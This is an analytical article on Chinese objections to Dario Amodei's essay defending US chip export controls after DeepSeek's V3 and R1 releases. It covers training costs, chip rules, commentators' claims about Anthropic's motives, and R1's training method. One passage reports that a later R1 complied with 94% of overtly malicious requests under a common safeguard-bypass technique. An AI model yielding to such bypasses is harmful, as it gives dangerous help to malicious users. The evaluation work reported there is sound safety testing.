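# Chinese objections to Dario Amodei's essay "On DeepSeek and Export Controls"

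## What did Amodei argue, and what prompted it?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive and a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, published the essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* on January 29, 2025. In it he defended US export controls, which ban or require licenses for the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and called for stricter ones. He wrote it after the Chinese company DeepSeek suddenly became famous for cheap and capable models, which had led many people to conclude that the controls had failed. Chinese commentators soon attacked both the essay's account of DeepSeek and its aim of keeping China from getting the most powerful AI.

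### DeepSeek and the chip rules

DeepSeek is a subsidiary of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades using machine learning. In December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3, a language model. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company's researchers rated V3 about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million, the source of the "$6 million" figure in the public debate. The researchers added that this sum left out the cost of earlier research and experiments.

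DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 on January 20, 2025, as an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. R1 starts from V3's base model and adds reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems in mathematics or programming and earns a reward when a program confirms that its final answer is correct. Through this training, the model gradually learns to reason at length before it replies. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that this method raised the score of a preliminary version, R1-Zero, from 15.6% to 77.9% on a well-known American mathematics competition.

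By January 27, DeepSeek's app had become the most-downloaded free app in Apple's US store, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Nvidia's shares fell by just under 17% that day. The company lost $593 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss of any company on Wall Street, the Hawaii Tribune-Herald reported in *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. Investors feared that if good models needed so little computing, the world would need fewer chips. Rush Doshi, one of the experts quoted in *DeepSeek* (Froman, 2025) for the Council on Foreign Relations, described two camps in the Washington policy debate. One held that US export controls still worked and that DeepSeek must have relied on chips it could not admit to having. The other thought the controls were a mistake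 because DeepSeek had got around them, through ingenuity or other means.

The export controls date from October 7, 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified them in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) on the grounds that China used such technology to build weapons and speed up military decisions, and also to commit human rights abuses. The rule restricted chips that exceeded two limits, one on processing power and one on the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia's H100 exceeded both, so Nvidia made the H800, a version with slower connections, and sold it legally in China for about a year.

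In October 2023 the US government closed that gap with new rules that barred the H800. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) explains that the rules dropped the connection-speed test and added a limit on performance density, the processing power packed into a given area of chip. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has fewer processing cores than the H100 but fast memory, so it is better suited to running a finished model than to training a new one. The H20 was still legal when Amodei wrote. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) lists two further steps before the essay: controls on high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, and on January 15, 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme meant to stop Chinese firms from getting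 the chips through third countries. The government later changed several of these rules.

Amodei had already defended the controls in the Wall Street Journal on January 6, two weeks before R1 came out. He wrote that article, *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (Amodei and Pottinger, 2025), with Matt Pottinger, who had been deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration. They called the controls effective and cited the head of a leading Chinese AI firm, who had named the chip embargo as his main obstacle. They did not name him, but the description fits DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who had said much the same in July 2024. Amodei and Pottinger wanted the government to close the remaining workarounds, such as shell companies that set up data centers abroad. They considered Huawei's Ascend chips much weaker than Nvidia's and too scarce even for China's own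 needs. Success, they wrote, could bring advances in medicine and energy, and "could also extend American military pre-eminence."

### Why cheaper training does not mean fewer chips

DeepSeek's success seemed to weaken the case for export controls. If $6 million is enough to build a model nearly as good as the American ones, a country apparently doesn't need huge stocks of chips. Amodei replied that DeepSeek's releases made the controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". He began his argument with how AI companies spend their money.

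Amodei started from the scaling curve, the relation between what a company spends on training a model and how capable the model becomes. He had led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI and co-written the 2020 paper on scaling laws, as the programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted in a post also titled *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. In Amodei's hypothetical example, a $1 million model solves 20% of some set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. If a new method doubles efficiency, the 40% model costs $5 million and the 60% model $50 million. In practice, a company keeps its $100 million budget, or raises it, and trains a model that solves more than 60% of the tasks. Amodei argued that because a more capable model is worth so much, companies put each gain in efficiency into capability, and total spending keeps rising. American and Chinese companies would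 both use DeepSeek's methods this way, and those with more chips would gain more from them.

Amodei granted that V3 contained "genuine and impressive innovations", but held that the resulting cost was about what anyone following the field should have expected. He singled out the model's handling of the key-value cache, the memory of earlier text that a model uses as it generates more, and its use of "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model works on any one word. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time.

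Amodei guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year. Matching a model that cost C to train would then cost C × 4^(−t) after t years. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before the essay, so matching it would cost about 2.8 to 4 times less, which is Amodei's "3-4x". V3 was also weaker than Sonnet and GPT-4o. He estimated the gap at a factor of 2 on the scaling curve, meaning that an American company could have reached V3's level for half the money. Multiplying 4 by 2 gives 8, so he considered it "totally normal" for a model like V3 to cost an eighth as much as the American models.

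Amodei gave Sonnet's cost only as "a few $10M's". If we assume $30 million, the on-trend cost for V3 would be an eighth of that, or $3.75 million. DeepSeek reported $5.6 million, which is only about 5.4 times cheaper than Sonnet, so V3 falls a little short of the trend. This is what Amodei meant when he called DeepSeek "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

The result depends on Sonnet's exact training cost, which Amodei did not disclose. DeepSeek's reported cost matches an eightfold reduction if Sonnet cost about $45 million, and is a larger reduction if Sonnet cost more, which "a few" tens of millions does not rule out. Eight is also the top of Amodei's range. He counted the 9 to 12 months up to the date of the essay, but DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December, and elsewhere he described the American models as 7 to 10 months older. Over 7 to 10 months, the cost would be expected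 to fall by a factor of 4.5 to 6.3, to between $4.7 million and $6.7 million if Sonnet cost $30 million. V3's reported cost is near the middle of that range. None of these calculations makes V3 a miracle, but they suggest that "on trend" is a safer description than "probably not even that".

Others have independently reached the milder conclusion. CSIS judged V3's efficiency consistent with existing trends and cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that better algorithms alone yield a threefold efficiency gain each year. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to V3's size and training data and predicts about 2.5 million chip-hours, compared with the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. This makes the reported amount of computing believable, but it does not show how good a model that computing should produce, which is the part of the comparison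 Amodei cared about.

Amodei also discounted the $6 million because it covered only a single training run, while the ideas behind the run came from years of research on a large stock of chips. According to press reports that Amodei said he could not confirm, DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion. He guessed that this was within a factor of 2 or 3 of what the major American AI companies owned. On those figures, DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly lower than that of its American rivals.

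The other reason concerned R1, the model that had caused the stir. Amodei found it much less interesting than V3 and thought it essentially repeated what OpenAI had done with o1 a few months before. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that companies were all still spending little on it, and going from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains. For a short while, any company with a strong base model could therefore build a good reasoning model cheaply. He expected this to end as spending on this training rose to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

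### Millions of chips and two possible worlds

Amodei based his case for export controls on AI that did not yet exist. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027, and to require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. He was certain that several American companies would have those chips but unsure whether China would, and he described how the world might look in either case.

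Amodei argued that if China gets the chips, the world will be "bipolar", with both the United States and China having "countries of geniuses in a datacenter". He did not expect the balance to hold. Even if the two countries had equally good AI systems, he thought, China could probably direct more talent, money and attention to military uses, and it already had a large industrial base. It might then pull far ahead of every other country, "not just for AI but for everything". Amodei gave this judgement only a few sentences and no figures, but it is important to his argument because it implies that the United States would probably fall behind even if it matched China in AI, which rules out parity as a goal.

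Amodei argued that if China cannot get the chips, only the United States and its allies will have such systems for a time. He called this a "unipolar" world, a word to which Chinese readers would object. He thought the lead might grow because AI systems can eventually help build smarter ones, whereas a head start in most technologies shrinks as others copy it. The country with the best models would have the best help in designing the next ones, so he suggested that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

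The supply of chips therefore decides between the two worlds, so Amodei considered how China might obtain millions of them. He wrote that China's own industry could not make competitive chips any time soon, and quoted his article with Pottinger on Huawei. He argued that smuggling could not fill the gap either, because a trade worth $1 billion can be hidden, but one worth $10 billion is hard to hide and one worth $100 billion is harder still. DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips are a twentieth of one million. That left legal purchase, which the US government can forbid. He therefore concluded that "well-enforced" export controls are the only thing that can keep millions of chips from China, and the most important factor in whether the world becomes unipolar or bipolar.

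The argument depends heavily on when very powerful AI arrives. If it arrives within two years, China's chip-makers have no time to catch up and a ban on chip sales is decisive. The later it arrives, the more the outcome depends on what Huawei and its suppliers can build by then. Export controls on finished chips do not limit what they can build, although controls on chip-making machines may slow them.

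Amodei also had to explain why DeepSeek had so many Nvidia chips if the controls worked. According to figures from the consultancy SemiAnalysis, cited by CSIS, DeepSeek had at least 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s. The H100s, if they existed, must have been smuggled, though Nvidia maintained that DeepSeek's work complied fully with the rules. DeepSeek had probably received the H800s before they were banned in October 2023. The H20s were legal, and Amodei wanted them banned. He took this mix of chips as a sign that the controls were "actually working and adapting", since without them DeepSeek would probably have owned only H100s. But about three-fifths of the chips in these figures were H20s, which the United States still allowed Nvidia to sell, so the figures show at least as clearly how much the controls had let through.

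The essay is more guarded than its conclusion suggests. Amodei did not regard DeepSeek itself as an adversary. He called its staff "smart, curious researchers who just want to make useful technology", and saw the danger in the authoritarian government they answer to, citing its human rights violations and aggression abroad. He took no position on reports that DeepSeek had used distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, to learn from Western systems. He admitted that it was unclear whether a unipolar world would last. In a footnote, he said that the aim was to keep China from "gaining military dominance", not to deny it the benefits of powerful AI in science, medicine and quality of life, which he said everyone should share. He did not explain how China would receive those benefits without the systems that produce them.

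Amodei bases his argument on democracy and military power. He wants export controls to keep "democratic nations at the forefront of AI development" and to prevent the harm the Chinese Communist Party might do with a technological advantage. Although his company made its name in AI safety, he says almost nothing about the risk that AI systems themselves might be dangerous or hard to control. He never uses the word "safety" or suggests that American developers would use a lead over China to slow down and test their models more carefully. A safety concern did come up a week later, in an interview that Schneider (2025) published as *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, whose topics included DeepSeek's willingness to generate information about bioweapons.

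## Why did Chinese commentators see self-interest and containment?

Amodei's essay may have drawn more attention in China than in the United States, according to Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, which describes reactions in several WeChat groups its author belonged to. Many of the Chinese AI engineers, product managers and investors in these groups thought Amodei was partly right but had left out important facts, and they found the essay "small-minded". One member wrote, "Blowing out someone else's candle won't make yours shine any brighter." Another, an engineer, complained that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI were all calling for restrictions on Chinese AI, and said the matter was now "about politics, about picking sides".

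These commentators were responding to the essay itself. Many other Chinese critics were responding to an interview Amodei gave a week later, or to a policy paper Anthropic published in May 2026. The later critics made similar charges but had access to more of Amodei's reasoning.

### Anthropic's business

The most detailed attack on Amodei's motives is *Why is Anthropic's CEO so hostile towards DeepSeek and Chinese AI?*, published in GenAI Assembling, the newsletter of an AI community group that holds events in the San Francisco Bay Area. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency site, reposted a rougher but longer English version. The author and the Chinese outlet that first ran the piece remain unknown, and neither version names them. The text is undated, but the author wrote it after January 29, 2025 and before Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on February 24.

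The commentator began by contrasting the essay with *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which Amodei had described a few months earlier how AI could cure diseases and reduce poverty. Now Amodei wanted to keep chips from China and used the phrase "unipolar world", which shocked the commentator, who saw a "hint of hypocrisy". The commentator also accused Amodei of contradicting himself about smuggled chips, but most of the piece is about what Anthropic stood to gain.

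Anthropic had no reasoning model on sale when R1 appeared. Once it launched one, the author argued, customers would ask how it compared with R1, what it had cost to train, and why Claude was the most expensive model for developers while DeepSeek was among the cheapest. R1 had also learned to reason without human feedback, and Amodei was one of the main inventors of training from human feedback. The author concluded that Amodei had to belittle R1 before his own product came out. The author also saw a deeper conflict between an American approach that improves models by adding computing power and a Chinese one that improves them through efficiency. In this account, Anthropic had staked its future on computing power, so Amodei could not admit that efficiency might replace it, and he naturally believed that cutting off chips would stop Chinese AI.

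In the half of the essay that only Coinlive carries, the author says Anthropic's reputation for safety was a selling point aimed above all at the US government. But Stargate, the data-center project that the White House announced in January 2025, had gone to OpenAI and SoftBank. Amodei had also supported a California AI safety bill that most of Silicon Valley opposed, which left him isolated under the new administration. The author read Amodei's January 6 article, which praised Trump's chance to keep America's lead, as a bid for cooperation, and the DeepSeek essay as a more radical bid. The author called a hard line on China the proposal "easiest for the White House to understand".

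The author's theory is partly plausible. Anthropic was about to launch a reasoning model, which gave it a reason to play down a rival's. But the quick launch is equally consistent with Amodei's point that reasoning models were briefly cheap to build. The theory is weaker on export controls. Amodei had called for stricter ones two weeks before R1 came out, and the author conceded that "he has always been like this". Competition with R1 might explain the essay's tone and timing, but not his existing support for stricter controls.

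Later events count against the idea that Amodei would say whatever won federal contracts. In February 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic remove Claude's safeguards to allow unrestricted military use. Anthropic refused, and within days President Trump barred it from all federal contracts.

### What Amodei said a week later

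Amodei made the argument about safety that the essay lacks in an interview with Schneider, published on February 5, 2025, on Schneider's newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk. He said that if the United States and China are level, both will push ahead as fast as they can, because AI has so much economic and military value. Any American attempt to regulate AI then meets the objection that China will "just jump ahead and beat us", which Amodei called "absolutely correct".

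Amodei's solution was a safety buffer. If American developers were two years ahead, they might spend six months making their systems safe and still be 18 months ahead. A country can lengthen its lead by speeding up, but then it has less time to be careful. Slowing its rival down gives it more time, and he thought export controls did this. He considered two years the largest lead the United States could achieve, and admitted that the plan "may be futile".

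A lead over China helps only if someone uses it for safety work. American companies also race each other, and one that stopped for six months would fall behind its American rivals whatever China did. Amodei answered that one law can bind all the American companies, whereas no authority can bind both the United States and China. But he did not name a law that would make the companies use the lead for safety. Without one, export controls lengthen the lead and leave each company free to use it to build more capable models.

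Amodei also replied to the suspicion that he was hostile to China itself. He said he was concerned about "a form of government and how they'll use the technology", and that his view would be completely different if China had liberalized over the previous 10 or 15 years. He welcomed Chinese researchers and hoped that DeepSeek would copy Anthropic's safety methods.

He also explained how China could benefit from powerful AI without owning it. American companies would rent out access to their models over the internet for work such as developing drugs or producing energy more efficiently, and would block requests about hydrogen bombs or finding nuclear submarines. He thought the two countries would need some form of international governance of AI in the long run, and he wanted the United States to lead in setting it up and to negotiate "from a place of strength". He said the plan was not to "crush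 our adversaries", which he didn't think would work anyway.

Several WeChat accounts translated the interview in full. One translation that included Amodei's remarks on authoritarian government was taken down, but others stayed up. ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek* collected the responses later that month. The WeChat account AI趋势全天候 agreed that AI safety matters but warned against people who use it "as a shield to enforce technological hegemony". Another account, 智东西, found Amodei's views "rather extreme" and thought he had exposed the real logic of American policy.

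The account 风投十年 accused Amodei of an astonishing double standard. In its summary, he was arguing that DeepSeek's model is unsafe and that Chinese researchers have no future at the frontier without the best chips, so they might as well come to America. Amodei had not put it so bluntly, but he did say that his "number one hope" for DeepSeek's engineers was that they would come and work in the United States, for Anthropic or another company. Welcoming people while distrusting their government is not a contradiction, but a Chinese reader could fairly notice that the two policies would keep the chips in America and bring the engineers there too.

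An investment account, 子川投资笔记, gave the most careful reading. It attributed three conclusions to Amodei: the United States must stay ahead because it cannot judge how fast China is moving, containing China matters more than AI safety itself, and dialogue must take place on Western terms. It added that this shifted responsibility for AI's dangers onto China. The point about dialogue is close to what he said, since he wanted America to lead the talks from strength. The account is also right that he wanted the American lead first, but it misses part of his reasoning. He wanted the lead partly because he thought authoritarian states would use powerful AI badly, but also because it would give time for safety work. Whether a reader accepts that second reason depends on whether the six-month lead would ever be used that way.

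### State-linked media and the 2028 paper

Chinese state media focused on American restrictions on DeepSeek in the weeks after the January 2025 essay came out, and they appear not to have responded to the essay by name. In Global Times' *US' ban on DeepSeek shows ignorance of technology* (2025), Zhou Hongyi, founder of the cybersecurity company 360, criticized US agencies that had banned DeepSeek's products. In another article, he told the Global Times that Washington's "overreaction" showed it was afraid of DeepSeek's way of developing AI.

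That May, CICIR, a Beijing think tank tied to the Ministry of State Security, set out the wider charge of containment, also without naming Amodei. Its paper *The U.S. Enters the Trump 2.0 Era of AI Containment Against China* (2025) describes a policy in which Washington spreads American AI around the world while blocking the spread of Chinese AI. According to the paper, the goal is a "de-Sinicized" global AI ecosystem. The paper also notes that American critics of the AI Diffusion Rule feared strict licensing would push some countries toward China.

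A year later Anthropic proposed a program with both halves in *2028*, published on May 14, 2026, which describes two scenarios. In one, the United States and its allies are 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies write the rules for AI. In the other, Chinese developers are only months behind, and China gains more from AI by adopting it faster. To reach the first, Anthropic recommended tighter controls on chips and chip-making machines, action against distillation, and more exports of American AI. It expected the American lead to attract allies, who would enlarge the market for American AI and so strengthen the lead. The company wrote that it "deeply respects the Chinese people" and supported safety talks with Chinese experts, which it thought would go best while America was well ahead. Amodei had taken these positions in his interview, and they were now company policy.

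Science and Technology Daily, the official newspaper of China's Ministry of Science and Technology, replied within a week. In *Anthropic's Bid to Curb China's AI Sector Serves Its Own Business Interests*, Tang and Hu (2026) argued in three sentences that the paper was an attempt to safeguard Anthropic's "commercial interests" and that true technology companies despise the suppression of foreign peers.

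Science and Technology Daily followed this with a longer piece, *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), printed on May 30 and put online in June. Its reporters attributed three aims to Anthropic: to make itself look superior by portraying Chinese AI as dependent on American chips and models, to use political power against competitors, and to win customers abroad. Citing Morph, an American benchmarking company, they wrote that 50 million tokens (words or parts of words) of output cost two to three times more from Anthropic than from OpenAI, and dozens of times more than from DeepSeek. They also mentioned that Anthropic was hiring geopolitical analysts at up to $295,000 a year, and said that advising Washington on how to contain China was "clearly outside its lane".

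The article treats the alliance of democracies mainly as a market, though Anthropic presented it as a way to set humane rules for AI. There is some basis for this, since Anthropic asked the government to promote American AI abroad and would profit if the government did. But the reporters put aside "the merits of these proposals" at the start and never returned to them. Anthropic had accused the Chinese government of using AI to repress minorities in Xinjiang, censor speech and hack foreign companies. The article focuses on Anthropic's prices and doesn't address whether those accusations are true or whether they justify the controls.

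Anthropic also questioned its opponents' motives. In its 2028 paper, it wrote that the people in China who call export controls futile seem to be mainly officials and state media, who are probably trying to influence American policymakers. The engineers in the Geopolitechs writer's WeChat groups are a counterexample. One of them wrote a widely shared rebuttal of Amodei in early 2025, arguing that export controls could delay Chinese AI but not decide the outcome.

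### Does the motive matter?

Anthropic clearly has a commercial motive to support export controls. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the company's main competitors were whoever released strong models, and that DeepSeek's ability to keep releasing them depended on how many chips it could get. By this account, restricting chips restricts Anthropic's competition. That doesn't make Amodei wrong, because whether the controls keep large numbers of chips out of China doesn't depend on what Anthropic earns as a result. Other parties to the dispute have interests too. Science and Technology Daily, for example, supported its criticism of Anthropic by quoting a spokesperson for Nvidia, an American company that makes money by selling chips to China.

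The motive is a good reason to check claims that rest on Anthropic's private knowledge. In the essay, Amodei would not give the exact cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and he based his claim that it was superior partly on "internal" tests. In the interview, he said that DeepSeek's model had done worse than almost any other model in Anthropic's tests for dangerous information about bioweapons, but he gave no figures. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding made a similar complaint about the 2028 paper, comparing the company's appeals to exclusive knowledge to religious dogma.

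Public evidence supports some of these claims. The closest check on the bioweapons result is a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which Anthropic cites in the 2028 paper. A later version of R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The test covered malicious requests in general and was run by an American agency, so it is not a neutral confirmation of what Amodei said, but it does make weak safeguards at DeepSeek much more believable than his word alone. Anthropic also reported that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, so outsiders have little Chinese evidence to compare.

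Anthropic's treatment of its own Chinese customers is further evidence about its motives. It already refused to serve companies in China, and on September 4, 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* extended the ban to any company in the world that is more than half owned by Chinese companies. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that this would cost the company sales in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", and RTÉ's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* also reported this figure. Hughes's *Anthropic to Stop Selling AI Services to China-Owned Groups* (2025) reports that Anthropic understood it would lose some business to rivals.

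A company that talked about national security only to increase its sales would be unlikely to do this. But Anthropic could absorb the loss. It had just raised $13 billion, and Nicholas Cook, a lawyer with long experience in China, said in RTÉ's report that the immediate commercial effect might be modest. The effect may also have been smaller than forecast. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* cites a later Financial Times finding that companies including Ant Financial kept using Claude through foreign subsidiaries, cloud providers and other workarounds.

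Anthropic's stated reasons for the ban matter more than the income it gave up. Most concerned military and intelligence use, but the company also wanted to stop Chinese firms from using its models to develop their own AI and "compete globally" with American and allied companies. Because the ban reduced Anthropic's income now while protecting its position later, it is evidence against the accusation that the company merely wants quick profits, but not against the accusation that it wants weaker rivals.

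Science and Technology Daily has published both versions. Liang and Hu (2025), in *Anthropic's Ban Fails to Curb China's Booming AI Industry*, called the ban a loss for Anthropic because the company was giving up revenue and experience in a huge market. Eight months later, Hu Dingkun, one of the two writers, co-signed the short comment accusing Anthropic of guarding its commercial interests. The two articles are compatible only if Anthropic is giving up sales now for an advantage later, a claim that appears in neither article.

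The ban is hardest to reconcile with Amodei's statement in February 2025 that American companies could and should rent their models to people in China for medicine and energy. Seven months later his own company was refusing service even to a Chinese-owned drug developer in Singapore. He might reply that he was describing a future arrangement, with safeguards that do not yet exist. But the ban took effect immediately, and to the Chinese side it shows the weakness of the offer, because a country that rents its AI can lose access whenever the owner changes the terms.

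### How typical were the critics?

The critics do not represent all Chinese opinion, and some had admired Anthropic. The "hostile" essay praised Amodei's clarity and restraint when he writes about technology, and its author had once seen in Anthropic something of early Google's idealism. The engineer who wrote the popular rebuttal agreed with Amodei that DeepSeek's success was a predictable step, not a miracle. On Weibo, the user 宝玉xp said Amodei still played down DeepSeek but had now named it as a serious competitor. After the Pentagon dispute in 2026, a commenter whose words ChinaTalk chose for its headline pitied Anthropic as one of the "idealists" whom power would crush. Suspicion of Anthropic also extended beyond China. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only leading American developer that declined to sign a letter led by Nvidia's chief executive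 during that summer's dispute over open-weight models.

The best count of Chinese reactions to Western writing on AI comes from Calvin Duff, a British diplomat who studied the subject during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) examined 61 mainland Chinese sources on four essays about advanced AI. One was a later essay by Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which describes the Chinese Communist Party as a grave threat. Most of the sources (85%) took no position on the essay they described. AI Era, a WeChat account with millions of followers, even called Amodei "gentle and elegant".

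Duff's sample does not cover *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, and the four essays it does cover are mostly about the dangers of very powerful AI. Chinese readers can share a fear of losing control of AI and still resent a call for Washington to deny them chips. Many of the sources also left out the parts most likely to offend. Only 43% mentioned competition between the United States and China, and only 18% of those covering *The Adolescence of Technology* did. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, translated nearly all of that essay but dropped the paragraph that singles out the Communist Party. Duff thinks individual editors probably made most of these cuts, out of caution or because their readers care more about technology than geopolitics. A neutral summary that omits an essay's passages on China is weak evidence of how readers would have reacted to the full text.

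## Were the Chinese critics right about DeepSeek and about chip controls?

Amodei's Chinese critics disputed his facts as well as his motives. They accused him of contradicting himself about DeepSeek's chips, belittling R1 and overrating what export controls can do. On the first charge, they mostly misread the essay. Their complaint about R1 is fairer, though Amodei was right about how little R1 cost. Their doubts about export controls have held up best, but Washington changed its rules so often that strict controls were never properly tested.

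### Did Amodei contradict himself?

The commentator in GenAI Assembling thought Amodei had used a rumor about 50,000 smuggled chips to argue that DeepSeek could not have trained V3 for $6 million. Amodei then claimed that the export controls had not failed, forgetting, according to the commentator, that his earlier argument depended on chips that had got past them.

In a footnote to the essay, Amodei wrote that he took DeepSeek's $6 million training cost "at face value", although outsiders could not verify how much text DeepSeek had used in training. He used the 50,000 chips DeepSeek reportedly owned to estimate the company's total spending, including research and failed attempts, not to dispute the $6 million. The two figures are compatible, since DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, about 4% of those chips. In written testimony to the House science committee, Gregory Allen of CSIS also separated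 the cost of the final training run from the cost of development.

The commentator also described all 50,000 chips as smuggled. Amodei thought only the H100s, about a fifth of the total, must have been smuggled. He told ChinaTalk that the controls "were never really designed" to stop a company from getting tens of thousands of chips, so he did not think smuggling on that scale showed that they had failed. He claimed they could stop China from getting millions.

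Amodei's position has a different weakness from the one the commentator identified. He wrote that DeepSeek was not "substantially more resource-constrained" than American AI companies. If so, two years of export controls had done little to hold back China's best AI developer. His statement that the controls were "actually working" was therefore mostly a forecast about their effect on access to larger numbers of chips.

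It is also hard to say what Amodei would have counted as a failure of the controls. If DeepSeek had owned only a few chips, he could have credited the controls. It reportedly owned many chips of three kinds, and he took the mixture as a sign that the controls were adapting. He also wrote that "well-enforced" controls would keep millions of chips from China, so if China got them anyway, he could blame the enforcement. But governments have to choose between policies based on how they will actually enforce them.

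The essay implies that two outcomes would count against Amodei. China might obtain millions of chips despite serious enforcement, or a Chinese company might match the best American AI without that many chips. In another footnote, he made a forecast that people could check sooner. He expected the controls to make the gap in chips between DeepSeek and the American companies "grow greatly" with the next generation of data centers.

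### Was R1 a breakthrough?

The commentator also complained that Amodei refused to recognize what was new in R1. Before R1, developers relied heavily on people to compare a model's answers, and trained the model to give the kind of answer people preferred. R1-Zero, the preliminary version of R1, learned to reason without this human feedback or worked examples.

R1-Zero's training method was fairly simple. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and a program scored each one for correctness and format. The training algorithm calculated each answer's advantage, A = (r − m) / s, where r is the answer's score, m is the average of the 16 scores and s is their standard deviation. It then made answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. As training went on, the model checked its own work more often. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that words such as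 "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent.

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), the peer-reviewed version of this work, appeared in Nature that September. The results suggest that most of R1's reasoning ability came from this first step. The finished R1 scored 79.8% on the American mathematics competition, barely above R1-Zero's 77.9%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, R1-Zero did better, with 75.8% against 71.5%. But R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added thousands of example conversations and further training, some of it with reward models meant to capture human preferences. On a test of ordinary requests, the score rose from 24.7 to 87.6. The commentator's praise for learning without human feedback therefore fits R1-Zero better than the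 R1 that made DeepSeek famous.

Amodei's essay never mentions R1-Zero. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* asked whether the big companies already found R1-Zero's method obvious or Amodei was "deliberately underemphasizing" it. Outsiders could not tell, because OpenAI had not published how it trained o1. The commentator in GenAI Assembling noted that OpenAI had acknowledged that DeepSeek made its discoveries independently. Independent discovery is a real achievement, but it is compatible with Amodei's claim that R1 essentially repeated o1.

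R1 mattered more to researchers outside OpenAI and its closest rivals, because DeepSeek had published its method and released the model. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that almost all reinforcement learning work on language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way. Amodei judged R1 by what it added to the knowledge of a few leading companies, and he undersold what it added to public science.

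Amodei was right that producing R1 from V3 "was probably very cheap". DeepSeek's researchers later put the cost at $294,000. R1-Zero took 101,000 chip-hours on H800s, the finished R1 took another 41,000, and preparing training examples took 5,000. At $2 per chip-hour, the total is about 5% of what DeepSeek reported for V3. Like the V3 figure, it leaves out earlier experiments, which DeepSeek ran on a smaller model. The low cost supports Amodei's view that reasoning models were briefly cheap to build, but it does not make the idea behind the model less original.

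The Chinese critics disagreed with each other about R1. The engineer whose rebuttal Geopolitechs translated thought DeepSeek had pushed existing techniques to their limits without creating "new math" or a new framework for AI, which put him closer to Amodei on how new the work was. He also listed human feedback among the techniques that made DeepSeek strong, whereas the commentator admired R1 for doing without it.

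### Can export controls do more than delay China?

The engineer disagreed with Amodei about what follows from DeepSeek's success. He accepted that export controls make it harder for Chinese teams to get the best chips and may delay some breakthroughs. But he argued that AI developers everywhere build on published papers, open-source code and shared engineering practice, which chip controls can't stop from spreading. In the long run, he expected China to get around the controls through capital markets, supply chains and its own hardware. He compared AI to energy or cloud computing, where many countries eventually build the infrastructure, and contrasted it with nuclear weapons, which a country can be kept from developing.

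Amodei conceded much of this a week after his essay. When Schneider suggested that the controls would create customers for Huawei, Amodei agreed that Chinese chip-makers would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years. He thought this was "almost irrelevant", because the critical period would be 2026 and 2027, "or at the latest, 2030". Both men therefore thought the controls would delay China, but they disagreed about whether a delay matters. A two-year delay could become permanent if AI soon speeds up its own development, as Amodei thought possible, but if AI spreads like earlier technologies, the latecomer would be only two years behind.

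The engineer's argument is stronger for ideas than for hardware. A Chinese team can read a paper on the day it appears, but it still needs chips to train a larger model. He did not say when China's alternative hardware would be ready, so he did not answer Amodei's argument.

### Chip rules and chip supplies since the essay

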